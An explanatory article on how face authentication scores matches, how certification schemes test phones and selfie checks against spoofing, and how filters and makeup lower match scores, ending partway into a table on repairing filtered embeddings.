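# Face authentication and semantic edits: filters, makeup and other plausible changes to a face

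## How consumer apps recognise a face

Face authentication automatically checks whether the face in front of a camera belongs to a particular person, such as the owner of a phone or the holder of a bank account. People use it to unlock phones, approve payments, open bank accounts and prove who they are before a delivery shift. The software makes a one-to-one comparison between a new image and one the person supplied earlier. Face identification instead searches a collection of many people for the one who best matches a photograph.

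The new image is never identical to the stored one. Since the stored image was taken, the person may have aged, grown a beard, put on makeup or smiled, and a camera app may have smoothed their skin. A semantic edit is a change of this kind, which people can see and name and which leaves the face plausible. Most semantic edits are not meant to deceive the software, but researchers have shown that someone can deliberately choose one that makes it mistake them for another person or fail to recognise them.

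Much of the older research on fooling neural networks concerns pixel noise, which changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount and which people usually cannot see. Engineers have several established defences against it, but Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) knew of none against semantic edits in general, and set out to build one in *StyleAT*.

### From picture to score

The software follows a fixed sequence of steps from camera to decision, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*. First, a detector, which in recent systems is itself a neural network, finds the face and draws a box around it. To align the face, the software then locates a handful of landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates, shifts and rescales the picture so that the eyes always land in the same spots. Kilany and Mahfouz report that when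 the developers of FaceNet, a 2015 Google system, aligned the faces, accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63%, which eliminated about two thirds of the errors.

A second neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that software can compare with other such lists. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) crop each face to 112 by 112 pixels and reduce it to 512 numbers in *ArcFace*, a training method still in wide use. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) illustrates how much data the process discards: a surveillance frame of about two million pixel values shrinks to five landmarks, a crop of 12,544 pixels, 512 numbers and finally a single score.

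That score is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If *x* is the new embedding and *y* the stored one,

similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If each list is treated as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, the bottom divides out the arrows' lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. Arrows in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Some work, including *AuraMask* (2026), a project on image filters that disrupt face recognition, uses cosine distance instead. This is one minus the similarity, so a low number means a good match.

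The last step is the match threshold, the score above which the system treats two faces as the same person. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system built around an ArcFace network, uses a threshold of 0.35, chosen by experiment. This corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between the two embeddings. An angle that wide can still indicate a match because the embeddings have so many dimensions that those of strangers tend to be nearly 90 degrees apart, which makes 70 degrees unusual for two different people.

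Shapira and colleagues write the whole sequence as one expression, sim(*F*(*C*(*x*)), *F*(*C*(*x*ₑ))), where *x* is the new picture and *x*ₑ is the enrolled one. *C* crops and aligns each picture, *F* computes its embedding, and sim compares the two embeddings.

Face recognition algorithms don't score matches on a common scale. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a presentation by Grother, Ngan and Watson from NIST, the US government laboratory that benchmarks these algorithms, gives the scores from two commercial products for the same pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken some five years apart. Idemia's algorithm returned 7438.78 and Paravision's returned 0.38308, and both scores indicated a strong match. A score is also not the probability that the two photographs show the same person. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, based on how much security they want and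 how much inconvenience they will tolerate.

### How the network learns to separate people

An untrained network produces embeddings that are not useful for identifying people. Its developers train it on a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the person it shows, and adjust its internal settings until embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart.

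The plainest version of this comes from Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*. They train on triplets: an anchor photograph *a*, a positive *p* of the same person, and a negative *n* of somebody else. For every triplet they want

‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² + α < ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖²

where *f* gives the embedding and α is a safety margin. When a triplet breaks the rule, the shortfall counts as a loss, and each training step changes the network a little to reduce it. All embeddings have length one here, so the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and shrinking the one raises the other. Most random triplets obey the rule already and therefore contribute nothing. The hard ones matter, where two pictures of one person look unalike or two strangers look similar.

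ArcFace replaces triplets with a centre for each person in the training set, a direction around which that person's embeddings should gather. If θ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and its own centre, and θⱼ are the angles to everybody else's centres, the loss for that photograph is

−log [ e^(64 cos(θ + 0.5)) / ( e^(64 cos(θ + 0.5)) + Σⱼ e^(64 cos θⱼ) ) ]

The 0.5 is in radians, about 29 degrees. Training penalises each photograph as if it lay that much further from its own group's centre, so the network has to place it well inside the group rather than just over the border. Deng and colleagues trained one such network on half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, then tested it on a separate set of faces. Photographs lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of their own group, and the nearest other group was about 67 degrees away. After training, Deng and colleagues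 discard the training-set centres and keep only the part of the network that computes embeddings, so an app can enrol a customer whose face was not in the training data.

Neither formula has a term for makeup. A network learns to ignore lipstick only if the training collection contains the same person with and without it, because only then does the difference lipstick makes between two embeddings increase the loss. If each person wore the same makeup in every picture, the makeup would be as good a clue to identity as the shape of the jaw, and nothing in the training would keep the network from using it. A network's stability under makeup is therefore limited by how much each person's makeup varied across the training photographs.

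That argument is based on how the method works, but results on other kinds of change are consistent with it. ArcFace reached 99.82% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of celebrity photographs. It reached 95.45% on a version with wider age gaps between the two pictures of a person, and 92.08% on one with larger differences in pose. In both cases, Deng and colleagues found that the angles between pictures of the same person were wider and overlapped more with the angles between pictures of different people. Shapira and colleagues added deliberately edited faces to a network's training, which made the network harder to fool with such edits.

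Newer networks tolerate much more change in a face than older ones. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the Lennon pair, which their successors from 2021 and 2022 matched easily. Still, Grother and colleagues list cosmetics, ageing, injury and poor image quality among the changes that make a system miss a true match.

### Error rates and a worked example

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A higher threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so neither figure means much alone. Grother and colleagues report that, at a fixed FMR of one in a million, the FNMR of algorithms from the Denver firm Rank One Computing fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. A login may involve several comparisons, and the error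 rates for whole attempts are called the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR).

A further measure, d-prime, needs no threshold. It is the gap between the average same-person score and the average different-person score, in units of standard deviation:

d′ = (mean_same − mean_different) / √((σ²_same + σ²_different) / 2)

A larger d′ means the two groups of scores lie further apart. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework* (Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues, 2025) uses d′ to rank social media filters by how much they impair matching.

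An invented example shows how these figures are related. Suppose that scores between different people average 0, that scores of the phone's owner against their own stored face average 0.60, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then d′ is 7.5. If the maker wants an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the threshold must be about 0.30, because one value in 10,000 on a bell curve lies more than 3.72 standard deviations above the average, and 3.72 × 0.08 is about 0.30. The owner's average is almost 3.8 standard deviations above that threshold, so the phone rejects its owner about once in 13,000 tries.

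Now the owner changes their makeup, and their average score drops to 0.35. The threshold stays where it was. The average is now only two thirds of a standard deviation above it, and the phone rejects its owner about one time in four. Yet d′ has fallen only to 4.4, which still looks like a comfortable gap. A stricter maker who wants an FMR of one in a million fares worse:

| FMR the maker wants | Threshold | Owner's failures, usual look (average 0.60) | Owner's failures, new makeup (average 0.35) |
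|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.30 | about 1 in 13,000 | about 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.38 | about 1 in 330 | about 2 in 3 |

The same calculation applies to strangers. If a stranger used makeup to raise their average score against the owner's stored face from 0 to 0.20, they would pass the 0.30 threshold on about one try in nine, even though their average score would still be far below the owner's.

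Trying again helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. The makeup and the light stay the same between attempts and the score barely changes, so a person who has just failed will probably fail again. With independent attempts that each failed one time in four, five failures in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times. Real scores also do not follow a neat bell curve, and the curve fits worst in the tails, where the rare errors occur. Testers can measure the different-person tail much better than the same-person tail. Ozturk and colleagues took three photographs each of 1,000 people, which gave them almost 4.5 million different-person scores, enough to measure an FMR of 1 in 10,000. They had only 3,000 same-person scores, far too few to measure an FNMR of 1 in 13,000.

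### Device unlock: Face ID

Apple's Face ID shows what a manufacturer can do when it controls the camera, the chip and the stored face. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the phone first checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the screen. It then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to make a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image. Foundation alters the colour of a face far more than its shape, so at least the depth map should change little under makeup.

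The camera randomises the order of its captures, projects a device-specific pattern and digitally signs the result to make it harder to substitute fake data. The data goes to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip that the phone's main software cannot read. A neural network there computes a "mathematical representation", Apple's term for a template or embedding, and compares it with the enrolled one. Another network detects attempts to fool the system with photos or masks. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the company developed its matching networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images, and the enrolled data never leaves the device.

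Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than one in a million when a single appearance is enrolled. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode.

Face ID also updates its stored template over time. After a successful match, it may keep the newly computed representation if the quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. If a face fails to match but scores above a second, lower threshold, and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another picture and adds the new representation to the enrolled data. It discards this representation if the user stops matching against it, or after a finite number of matches.

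Apple says this lets the system follow changes in makeup and facial hair. For a larger change, such as shaving off a full beard, the system requires the passcode before it updates. In the worked example, the owner's average had dropped from 0.60 to 0.35 because the new look was far from the stored one. Updating moves the stored look towards the new one, which raises the average again. The passcode provides separate evidence of who is holding the phone, so the update does not rely on the weakened face match alone.

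### The selfie check

A bank, dating or delivery app that compares faces itself has a harder job, because it must rely on whatever phone the customer owns, which usually means an ordinary colour camera, and on whatever earlier picture it can get.

*Engineering Safety with Uber's Real-Time ID Check* (Sachdeva, Kovalev and Bajaj, 2017) is an early account of the practical problems. Uber wanted to know that the person driving was the person it had screened. Its engineers first had the phone find the face in the selfie, but many drivers had cheap Android phones that did this badly or not at all, so the engineers moved this step to a server. They also changed the app's background from black to white so that the screen would light up drivers' faces at night. Glasses lowered the match scores, so the app began asking drivers to take them off and try again. Well over 99% of drivers passed in the first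 months, and most of the mismatches came from unclear profile photos, the stored images that selfies were compared with.

The stored image that a new selfie is compared with varies a lot between companies. Monzo's *Why we need a selfie during signup* explains that the bank checks a selfie video against the customer's photo ID. Revolut, another app-based bank, asks some credit applicants for a new selfie and compares it with the one from when they joined, according to its *Credit Selfie Check Information Notice*. Deliveroo uses software from the identity-checking company Onfido to compare a rider's new selfie with an earlier selfie or a photo ID, according to *Selfie checks to keep your account secure*. An identity document can be many years old, and Grother and colleagues note that its printed photograph is of worse quality than the copy on a passport's chip. A comparison with a photo ID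 may therefore involve changes in age and camera as well as makeup.

On a dating app, the edit may well be in the reference photos. Tinder's *Face Check scan* describes how the company checks a video selfie for signs that it shows a live person and has not been digitally altered, then compares it with the user's profile photos. People choose those photos to look good, and filtered ones are not unusual.

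Much of this happens away from the phone. Tinder keeps the face data on Amazon's servers for as long as the account exists. Revolut stores it encrypted on its own servers, according to its *Biometric Information Notice*. But if an app relies on Face ID, Apple tells it only whether the authentication succeeded. A single bank can use both methods, with Face ID for everyday logins and its own selfie check for something like a loan.

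None of these companies describes anything like Face ID's automatic updating after a near miss. In *Identity verification* (2020), Uber asked UK couriers who had grown a beard or dyed their hair to contact support. The consequences of a mismatch also differ. Deliveroo riders can ask for a staff member to look at the selfie instead. Revolut may request a video and voice recording if it cannot verify a customer automatically, but it withholds credit for the time being if the customer's selfie fails to match. Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes a temporary block, followed by a review that may end in deactivation. A courier who gets a false non-match because of a new look can therefore lose working time, whereas a phone's owner would only have to type a passcode.

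### The order of checks inside a phone

A face has to pass other checks besides matching. *Facial Recognition Research* (Gonzalez and Moles, 2022), a study for the security company IOActive, examined the face unlock software of the OnePlus 7 Pro, an Android phone with an ordinary selfie camera. The phone is old now, but the account is unusually concrete.

The app first checked that the picture showed a whole face, bright enough and turned to the front, with open eyes. It then computed a liveness score, meant to distinguish a real face from a printed one. After that, it extracted the face's features and called the phone's secure hardware, which compared them and returned a match score. The phone unlocked if the match was positive and another value, which the programmers named "hackerValue", was below a fixed limit. Gonzalez and Moles also tried photographs and masks on this phone and four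 others of its generation, and all five accepted a fake of at least one volunteer.

This design checks liveness and identity separately. A living person in heavy makeup should pass the liveness check, and whether the makeup causes an error then depends on the matcher. An edit made by computer differs from makeup because it must reach the software either on a screen or print held up to the camera or as a file that bypasses the camera.

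### Deliberate edits and their aims

Kilany and Mahfouz define an adversarial example as an image deliberately altered to mislead a neural network. They mostly mean changes that people cannot see. Shapira and colleagues also include visible changes of age, pose, expression or accessories, provided that a human observer would still recognise the person. Under this broader usage, a beauty filter is an adversarial example if somebody chooses it to mislead the matcher, but only a semantic edit if they apply it for fun, even if it causes the matcher to fail.

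An attacker may try impersonation, which makes one person match another person's stored face, or dodging, which stops a person from matching their own. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging obfuscation. Dodging is useful to people who don't want to be matched, such as banned users opening new accounts. Tinder compares each new face with those of its other accounts, and Uber looks for people it has banned who sign up again with photos from an old account. Dodging seems pointless at a login, where it only locks people out of their own accounts.

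Impersonation is also harder than dodging, at least in principle. An edit that dodges recognition only has to move the embedding out of the region around the person's stored face, and almost any direction will do. Impersonation requires moving it into the particular region around somebody else's. Shapira and colleagues study mainly dodging because, they reason, an attacker who will accept any error is harder to defend against. That makes sense for building a defence, but a high success rate at dodging is weak evidence that a stranger could get into an account.

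## What attacks the security tests assume

Phone makers and identity-checking companies pay laboratories to test their face checks under published rules. These rules cover three kinds of attacker: a stranger who shows their own face; someone who holds up a photo, screen or mask; and someone who replaces the camera's picture with another. Google writes the rules for Android phones. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, certifies both the face sensors in devices and the selfie checks that compare a customer with an identity document. NIST publishes guidelines for US government services, and CEN, the European standards body, has a specification on faked camera feeds.

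### The stranger who makes no effort

In the simplest attack, someone picks up another person's phone and tries to unlock it with their own face. The false accept rate (FAR) measures how often this works. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (version 4.1, 2025), a laboratory can measure the FAR from ordinary logins, without anyone attempting a break-in. The laboratory enrols volunteers, records them logging in, and has the software compare each volunteer's recordings with everyone else's stored face.

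The number of volunteers limits what such a test can show. The stricter device certificates require 245 people, who form 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. Suppose that no pair matches. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *N* comparisons without an error is about e^(−*pN*). FIDO asks for 80% confidence, so the laboratory looks for the rate at which a clean result would occur only 20% of the time:

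e^(−*pN*) = 0.2, which gives *p* = 1.61 / *N*

For 29,890 pairs this is about 1 in 18,600, better than the required 1 in 10,000. The cheaper certificates need only 25 volunteers, or 300 pairs, so even a test with no false matches supports a claim no stronger than about 1 in 186. FIDO therefore sets their limit at 1 in 100 and requires the manufacturer to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with its own data. For selfie checks, the upper level requires 100 volunteers and a limit of 1 in 3,000. FIDO advises laboratories to exclude identical twins.

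Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* limits the false acceptance rate to 1 in 50,000. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logins, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower in every demographic group.

A low FAR is no evidence that a product would resist a deliberate attack, as FIDO notes. NIST lists this limitation of the FAR first among its reasons for restricting biometrics, and it accepts a face for login only together with a physical device the person owns.

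The laboratory uses the same sessions to measure the false reject rate, which FIDO caps at 5% or 7% depending on the certificate. Each volunteer logs in ten times, with some variation in conditions such as lighting, pose and expression. FIDO doesn't mention makeup here, and it allows the laboratory to collect everything in one visit. Most volunteers will therefore log in with the makeup they wore when they enrolled, so a low false reject rate is weak evidence that the product would accept someone who has changed their look.

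### The person with a photo, screen or mask

A presentation attack puts something deceptive in front of the camera. FIDO sorts the possible objects by the time, skill and equipment they take:

| Level | Effort | Examples for faces | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill | Printed photos, photos on a screen, cheap deepfake videos made from one photo | Yes |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Paper masks, videos of the person, cheap deepfakes made from several images | Yes |
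| C | More than a week, experts | Silicone and theatrical masks, 3D-printed faces, more sophisticated deepfakes | No |

Deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of a person. In this test, the attacker shows them on a screen in front of the camera.

The laboratory chooses six kinds of object from Level A and eight from Level B, and has to tailor four of the eight to the technology in the product. It makes one object of each kind for each of 15 volunteers, 210 in all, and presents every object ten times, for 150 tries per kind and 2,100 in total. To be certified, a device may accept each kind at most 15% of the time (22 of 150 tries). A better certificate requires at most 7% (10 tries). A selfie check has to meet the 7% limit for every kind and may accept at most 4% of all tries (84 of 2,100).

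A bad mask would make any product look secure, so FIDO requires the laboratory to check beforehand that each object is good enough, for instance by testing whether another face recognition system without presentation attack detection (PAD) accepts it. Android has a similar rule.

Android's testers also look for the product's weakest point before they start counting. They move the photo or mask around the phone in steps of ten degrees, note where it unlocks the phone most reliably, and run the test from there, with at least ten tries on each of at least ten enrolled faces. The share of tries that succeed is the spoof acceptance rate, and it helps decide which of three classes the phone's face unlock belongs to:

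| Android class | All kinds of object together | Level A | Level B | Any single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (formerly "strong") | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 (formerly "weak") | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 (formerly "convenience") | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

These are upper limits, and the class determines what a face can unlock. A Class 3 face check can release the cryptographic keys that protect an app's data, and the phone can go up to 72 hours before requiring a PIN or password. Apps can also use a Class 2 check, but it cannot release those keys, and the phone requires the PIN or password after a day at most, or sooner after four idle hours or three failed attempts. Apps cannot use a Class 1 check.

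The 7% limit for the top class drew criticism in 2023. *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that the figure should be closer to 1% for protection labeled strong. Frances Zelazny, the head of Anonybit, called 7% "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec called the specification "laughably bad". Both companies sell biometric products. Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, explained that 7% was a reasonable starting point because most fingerprint sensors at the time had a rate of about that, and that Google might lower the limit as sensors improved.

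The critics have a point, but the headline figure isn't the best evidence for it. If every try had an independent 7% chance, an attacker with five tries would get in 30% of the time, compared with 5% at the rate the critics preferred. The real difference is probably smaller, because repeated tries with the same photo are not independent. The last column of the table is more worrying. A Class 3 phone may accept one kind of object 40% of the time as long as the rates for the other kinds are low enough, and an attacker who knows which kind that is has no reason to use another. The measured rates are also imprecise, because Android recommends only enough tries for a margin of error of five percentage points. A phone that scores 7% could have a true rate anywhere between 2% and 12%.

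NIST has since adopted the limit. Its login guidelines require PAD for faces and recommend a rate below 7%, while its *Identity Proofing Requirements*, which apply when someone first proves who they are, require both PAD and a rate below 7% for remote checks. Both documents are stricter than a 2024 draft of the login guidelines, which only recommended PAD and suggested a limit of 15%. In comments on the draft, Meier asked for a limit of zero, but no test of ordinary size could show that a product meets it. Even if a product rejected all 2,100 of FIDO's tries, the formula above would show only that its true rate was probably below 1 in 1,300.

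### The person who replaces the camera feed

An injection attack feeds the software an image or video that the camera never took. In CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the attacker replaces the camera's data with another sample before the software extracts any features. The older international standard on presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, describes nine points where someone could attack a biometric system but covers only things physically shown to the sensor. A product can therefore pass a full set of photo and mask tests without being tested against injection.

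Phone makers can protect against this through the device's design because they control the path from the camera to the decision. Android's standard for a secure path is that someone who has taken over the phone's operating system still cannot read the raw face data or insert false data that would affect the result. A secure path is required for Classes 2 and 3 but not for Class 1. A bank that receives selfies from its customers' phones does not control the path.

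Under FIDO's rules for selfie checks, the manufacturer documents its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents but doesn't attempt an injection. FIDO says future versions may include such tests. NIST requires more of companies that verify identities remotely. They must use technical controls, such as checks for software that imitates a camera, to increase confidence that the picture comes from a genuine sensor. They must also analyse everything a person submits for signs of manipulation, test the analysis software on both genuine images and known fakes, and record how many fakes it misses, though NIST sets no maximum. For logins, NIST recommends checking the sensor but requires this only when the comparison happens on a central server.

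These rules are reaching the market gradually. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara, which certifies identity services, now offers assessments against both sets of guidelines. Companies certified under the previous version can wait to switch until their next assessment, which takes place every three years.

CEN's specification goes furthest, because it sets out how to test injection defences. It separates the method (the route by which false data enters the system) from the instrument (the false image or video). A system can block the route, recognise the fake, or do both. Evaluators rate each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires, and by how hard it is to obtain the product and the victim's face data. The product passes or fails depending on which attacks the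 evaluators can carry out and how those attacks rate.

Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by the test laboratory iBeta, explains how this works in commercial testing. Each factor adds to an attack's weight, and a product tested at the "Substantial" or "High" level faces attacks up to a certain total weight. If better tools make an attack easier, its weight falls, and a lower level's test may then include it. The result is not reported as a percentage. A standards expert quoted in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) said that security testers ask "did I get in or not?", in contrast to the statistics used in biometric testing.

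That makes sense for injection, because a method of bypassing the camera that works once will usually keep working, whereas a printed photo may work on one try and fail on the next because the light has changed. CEN approved its specification provisionally for three years, and iBeta expects an international standard in 2027.

### Where makeup and filters fit

FIDO's list of face attack objects does not include makeup in version 4.1, from January 2025, which appears to be the latest. The nearest entry is the theatrical mask, which belongs to Level C and so falls outside the test. The entries are only examples, and FIDO added deepfake videos to them in 2023. A laboratory could propose a face wearing makeup as one of its 14 kinds of attack object, subject to FIDO's approval, but no rule requires it to. Android's list is similar, with printed photos, photos and videos on screens, and 3D-printed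 masks.

The vocabulary that FIDO takes from the international standards defines a presentation attack broadly enough to include makeup, so the definition doesn't explain the omission. It covers any "biometric characteristic or object" used to interfere with the system, which can include a person's own face with makeup on it. According to the same vocabulary, PAD cannot infer intent. Software may be able to detect heavy makeup, but it can't tell whether the person is wearing it to get into somebody else's account. NIST has a similar difficulty with in-person checks, where staff must look for "unexpected non-natural materials" on a face, because foundation is non-natural but expected.

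Android has a measure that would suit makeup. The imposter acceptance rate, as Mohan defined it, covers someone who tries to sound or look like the target. But Android tells testers not to measure it separately for faces because, it says, the spoof acceptance rate already gives a lower bound, which does not show how high the rate might be. The two attacks also challenge different parts of the system, since the liveness check has to stop a good photo of the owner and the matcher has to stop a living stranger made up to look like them. Tests with live strangers assume the strangers make no effort to look like the owner, and tests that involve effort use copies of the owner's face, so neither measures how well the matcher rejects a living imitator.

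Filters and other computed edits fall into different categories depending on how they reach the software. An edited picture shown to the camera on a screen is a Level A presentation attack, and one sent directly to the software is an injection attack. If an app accepts uploads, as dating apps do for profile photos, the edited picture doesn't have to go through a camera, and neither kind of test applies.

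Under NIST's rule on signs of manipulation, a company could catch an edited selfie however it was submitted, but a harmless beauty filter is also a manipulation. The company would have to decide whether to reject a selfie with such a filter, ask for another picture or let it through. NIST recommends having people review the software's decisions.

An edit computed to exploit a particular network is a more specialised threat than a filter. FIDO quotes a passage from ISO/IEC 19989, a set of standards for evaluating the security of biometric systems. The passage covers tampering with a captured image when the attack exploits an algorithm's weaknesses, which would include computed facial edits. FIDO's own certification does not test for such attacks.

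### What the attacker wants from each app

Whether an edit is dangerous depends on what the app does with the result:

| Check | What impersonation achieves | What dodging achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | Opens another person's phone | Locks the owner out |
| Selfie to log in to a bank or get credit | Gives access in another customer's name | Gets the customer rejected |
| Selfie compared with a photo ID | Opens an account with somebody else's document | Gets the applicant rejected |
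| Selfie before a delivery shift | Lets somebody else work on the account | Stops the courier from working |
| Search for banned or duplicate accounts | Makes an innocent person look like a repeat user | Lets a banned user return, or one person open several accounts |

In the first four rows, the attacker has to impersonate someone to be accepted. In the delivery check, the account holder may be willing to lend the account to someone else. Unlike a thief with a stolen phone, that person has an accomplice who can provide good photos and may have some influence over the stored one.

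In the last row, the main threat is a dodger, who needs every comparison in the search to fail. Standard tests barely cover this. FIDO and Android count wrongful acceptances of attack objects, so they don't count it as an error when a product fails to recognise a disguised person. NIST allows companies to search for duplicates and limits false alarms to 1 in 1,000 searches, but it sets no limit on how many duplicates a search may miss. Companies must also have a person review any match before they turn an applicant away. This protects innocent people who resemble someone else, but it doesn't help with a dodger because there is no match to review.

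Large databases make dodging easier. Suppose a company has a million accounts and keeps to NIST's limit of one false alarm per 1,000 searches. Each search makes a million comparisons, so each comparison can produce a false match only about once in a billion times. In the invented example from the previous section, where scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold would have to rise from the phone's 0.30 to about 0.48. The search would then miss a returning user with their usual look, who scores 0.60 on average, about 7% of the time. With the new makeup, which lowered the average to 0.35, it would miss them about 95% of the time, compared with about 25% at the phone's threshold. A good modern network separates people better than this, but a stricter threshold always lets a smaller change escape a match.

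### What the attacker knows

Research on computed edits also makes assumptions about what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete network, including all its internal settings. Because the network is in effect a very long formula, the attacker can calculate how a small change to any part of the picture would alter the match score. The attacker can do the same for changes to a latent code, the compact set of numbers from which a generative model generates a face. Repeatedly making the changes that help most produces an edit fitted to that one network.

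In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the system's response. A score is useful because it shows whether the last change helped. A yes or no, which is all an app learns from Face ID, reveals much less. Trial-and-error attacks also need many tries. NIST's login guidelines allow five failures in a row, or ten if the system has adequate PAD, before they require a delay of at least 30 seconds between further attempts. After 50 failures in a row, or 100 with PAD, the system must disable the face check. FIDO limits selfie checks to five tries.

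An attacker can work around those limits with a surrogate model, a network they do have that stands in for the one under attack. It might be a freely available network trained with the ArcFace method. The attacker computes the edit with full white-box knowledge of the surrogate, then submits the finished picture to the real system. If the edit also works there, it has transferred. Transfer is plausible because networks trained for the same task on similar photographs tend to respond to similar features. It may fail if the real system aligns faces differently, uses another network or sets a stricter threshold.

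The certification rules take some account of what attackers know and can access. FIDO assumes that attackers know what is publicly known about a device and can easily buy one to practise on. This is realistic for a phone, but attackers can't buy the matcher on a bank's server. Limiting failed attempts protects that server reasonably well against trial and error, but much less against a transferred edit, because the attacker practises on the surrogate and may need only one try on the real account.

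## What ordinary filters and everyday makeup do to match scores

Everyday filters and makeup provide a baseline for deliberate attacks, because an edit computed to cause a face matcher to fail should at least disrupt matching more than one chosen for ordinary reasons.

Ozturk and colleagues ran the broadest test of filters, trying 125 from the American apps Instagram and Snapchat and the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu. Earlier studies covered about a dozen at most, usually filters that were popular at the time or hid a particular part of the face.

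### A sample of 125 filters

Ozturk and colleagues applied each of 326 filters to 30 photographs of ten people, subtracted the filtered pictures from the originals, and used a standard image-processing rule to classify every pixel as changed or unchanged. They sorted the filters into bins by the share of pixels changed (under 20%, 20 to 40%, and so on). No filter changed more than 80%. They took the same number of filters from each bin that had enough, which left 32 from Instagram, 20 from Snapchat, 52 from Meitu and 21 from Pitu. The sample covers a wide range of filters but isn't weighted by how often people use each one, so the averages don't describe a typical filtered photo.

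The faces came from a research collection of 500 men and 500 women, photographed under controlled conditions on three days. Ozturk and colleagues avoided phone pictures because phones also process images, which would have made the filter's effect hard to isolate.

The main comparison paired a filtered photo with an unfiltered one. If a person's three photos are A, B and C, the filtered version of A was compared with the unfiltered B and C, but never with the original A. The same-person scores therefore reflect both the filter and the ordinary differences between photos taken on different days. There were 6,000 same-person scores and about nine million scores between strangers for each filter.

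Ozturk and colleagues ran five recognition networks and gave detailed results for the best one, AdaFace. Without filters, its d-prime, the gap between the same-person and different-person scores in standard deviations, was 12.66. The table shows the average d-prime with filters, and how much it varied from filter to filter:

| Share of pixels changed | Instagram | Snapchat | Meitu | Pitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
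| Under 20% | 7.99 ± 2.87 | 8.09 ± 2.65 | 9.75 ± 0.59 | 10.09 ± 0.35 |
| 20–40% | 7.43 ± 2.27 | 5.15 ± 3.14 | 9.79 ± 0.54 | – |
| 40–60% | 9.66 ± 1.80 | – | 9.57 ± 0.59 | 10.05 ± 0.22 |
| 60–80% | 11.37 ± 1.38 | – | 9.80 ± 0.56 | 10.35 ± 0.36 |

The share of pixels a filter changes is a poor guide to how much it lowers match scores. On Instagram, the filters that changed the most pixels lowered scores the least, and on Meitu and Pitu the share made almost no difference.

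Changes to the shape of the face matter more. The five most harmful Instagram filters, with an average d-prime of 4.59, all distorted the face's shape drastically. The five least harmful averaged 12.06, hardly worse than no filter. Some of these changed the colours, but none changed the shape. The only Meitu filter that changed the shape significantly was also the most harmful of the Meitu filters. Filters that covered part of the face also lowered the scores.

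A colour filter can change nearly every pixel in a picture, while a filter that enlarges the mouth may change only a small area. The network is probably less sensitive to the colour change because it was trained on photographs of the same people under different lighting and from different cameras. The proportions of an adult's face vary much less from photo to photo, so they are a good clue to identity. Alignment cannot undo the enlarged mouth because it only adjusts the picture as a whole.

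The results for Instagram and Snapchat vary much more because the American apps had many humorous filters that deform the face, whereas the Chinese ones mostly added makeup or adjusted colours.

Ozturk and colleagues also compared photos with the same filter on both. This mainly shifted the scores between strangers, whereas filtering only one photo had mainly shifted the same-person scores. The d-prime was similar in both cases, so the strangers' scores must have moved closer to the same-person scores. In an app with a fixed match threshold, filtering one photo therefore mostly causes false rejections, while using the same filter on both mostly causes false matches.

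### How many people the filters lock out, and a partial repair

To test whether the damage was reversible, Ozturk and colleagues took the five most harmful filters from each app. They first trained a simple classifier to identify, from the embedding alone, which filter a photo had, if any. It was right every time for the Instagram and Snapchat filters, 89% of the time for Meitu and 83% for Pitu.

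They then trained a separate correction for each filter. If *e′* is the embedding of a filtered photo and *e* is the embedding of the same photo without the filter, the correction is a grid of numbers *W* that makes

‖*We′* − *e*‖²

as small as possible on average. This is a linear map, which means that each number in the corrected embedding is a weighted sum of the numbers in the filtered one. Training used 700 people, with another 100 to decide when to stop and 200 for the test. The whole procedure was repeated with five random divisions of the 1,000 people.

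The table shows AdaFace's false non-match rate (FNMR) before and after the repair:

| Five most harmful filters from | FMR of 1 in 10,000: before | After repair | FMR of 1 in 100,000: before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
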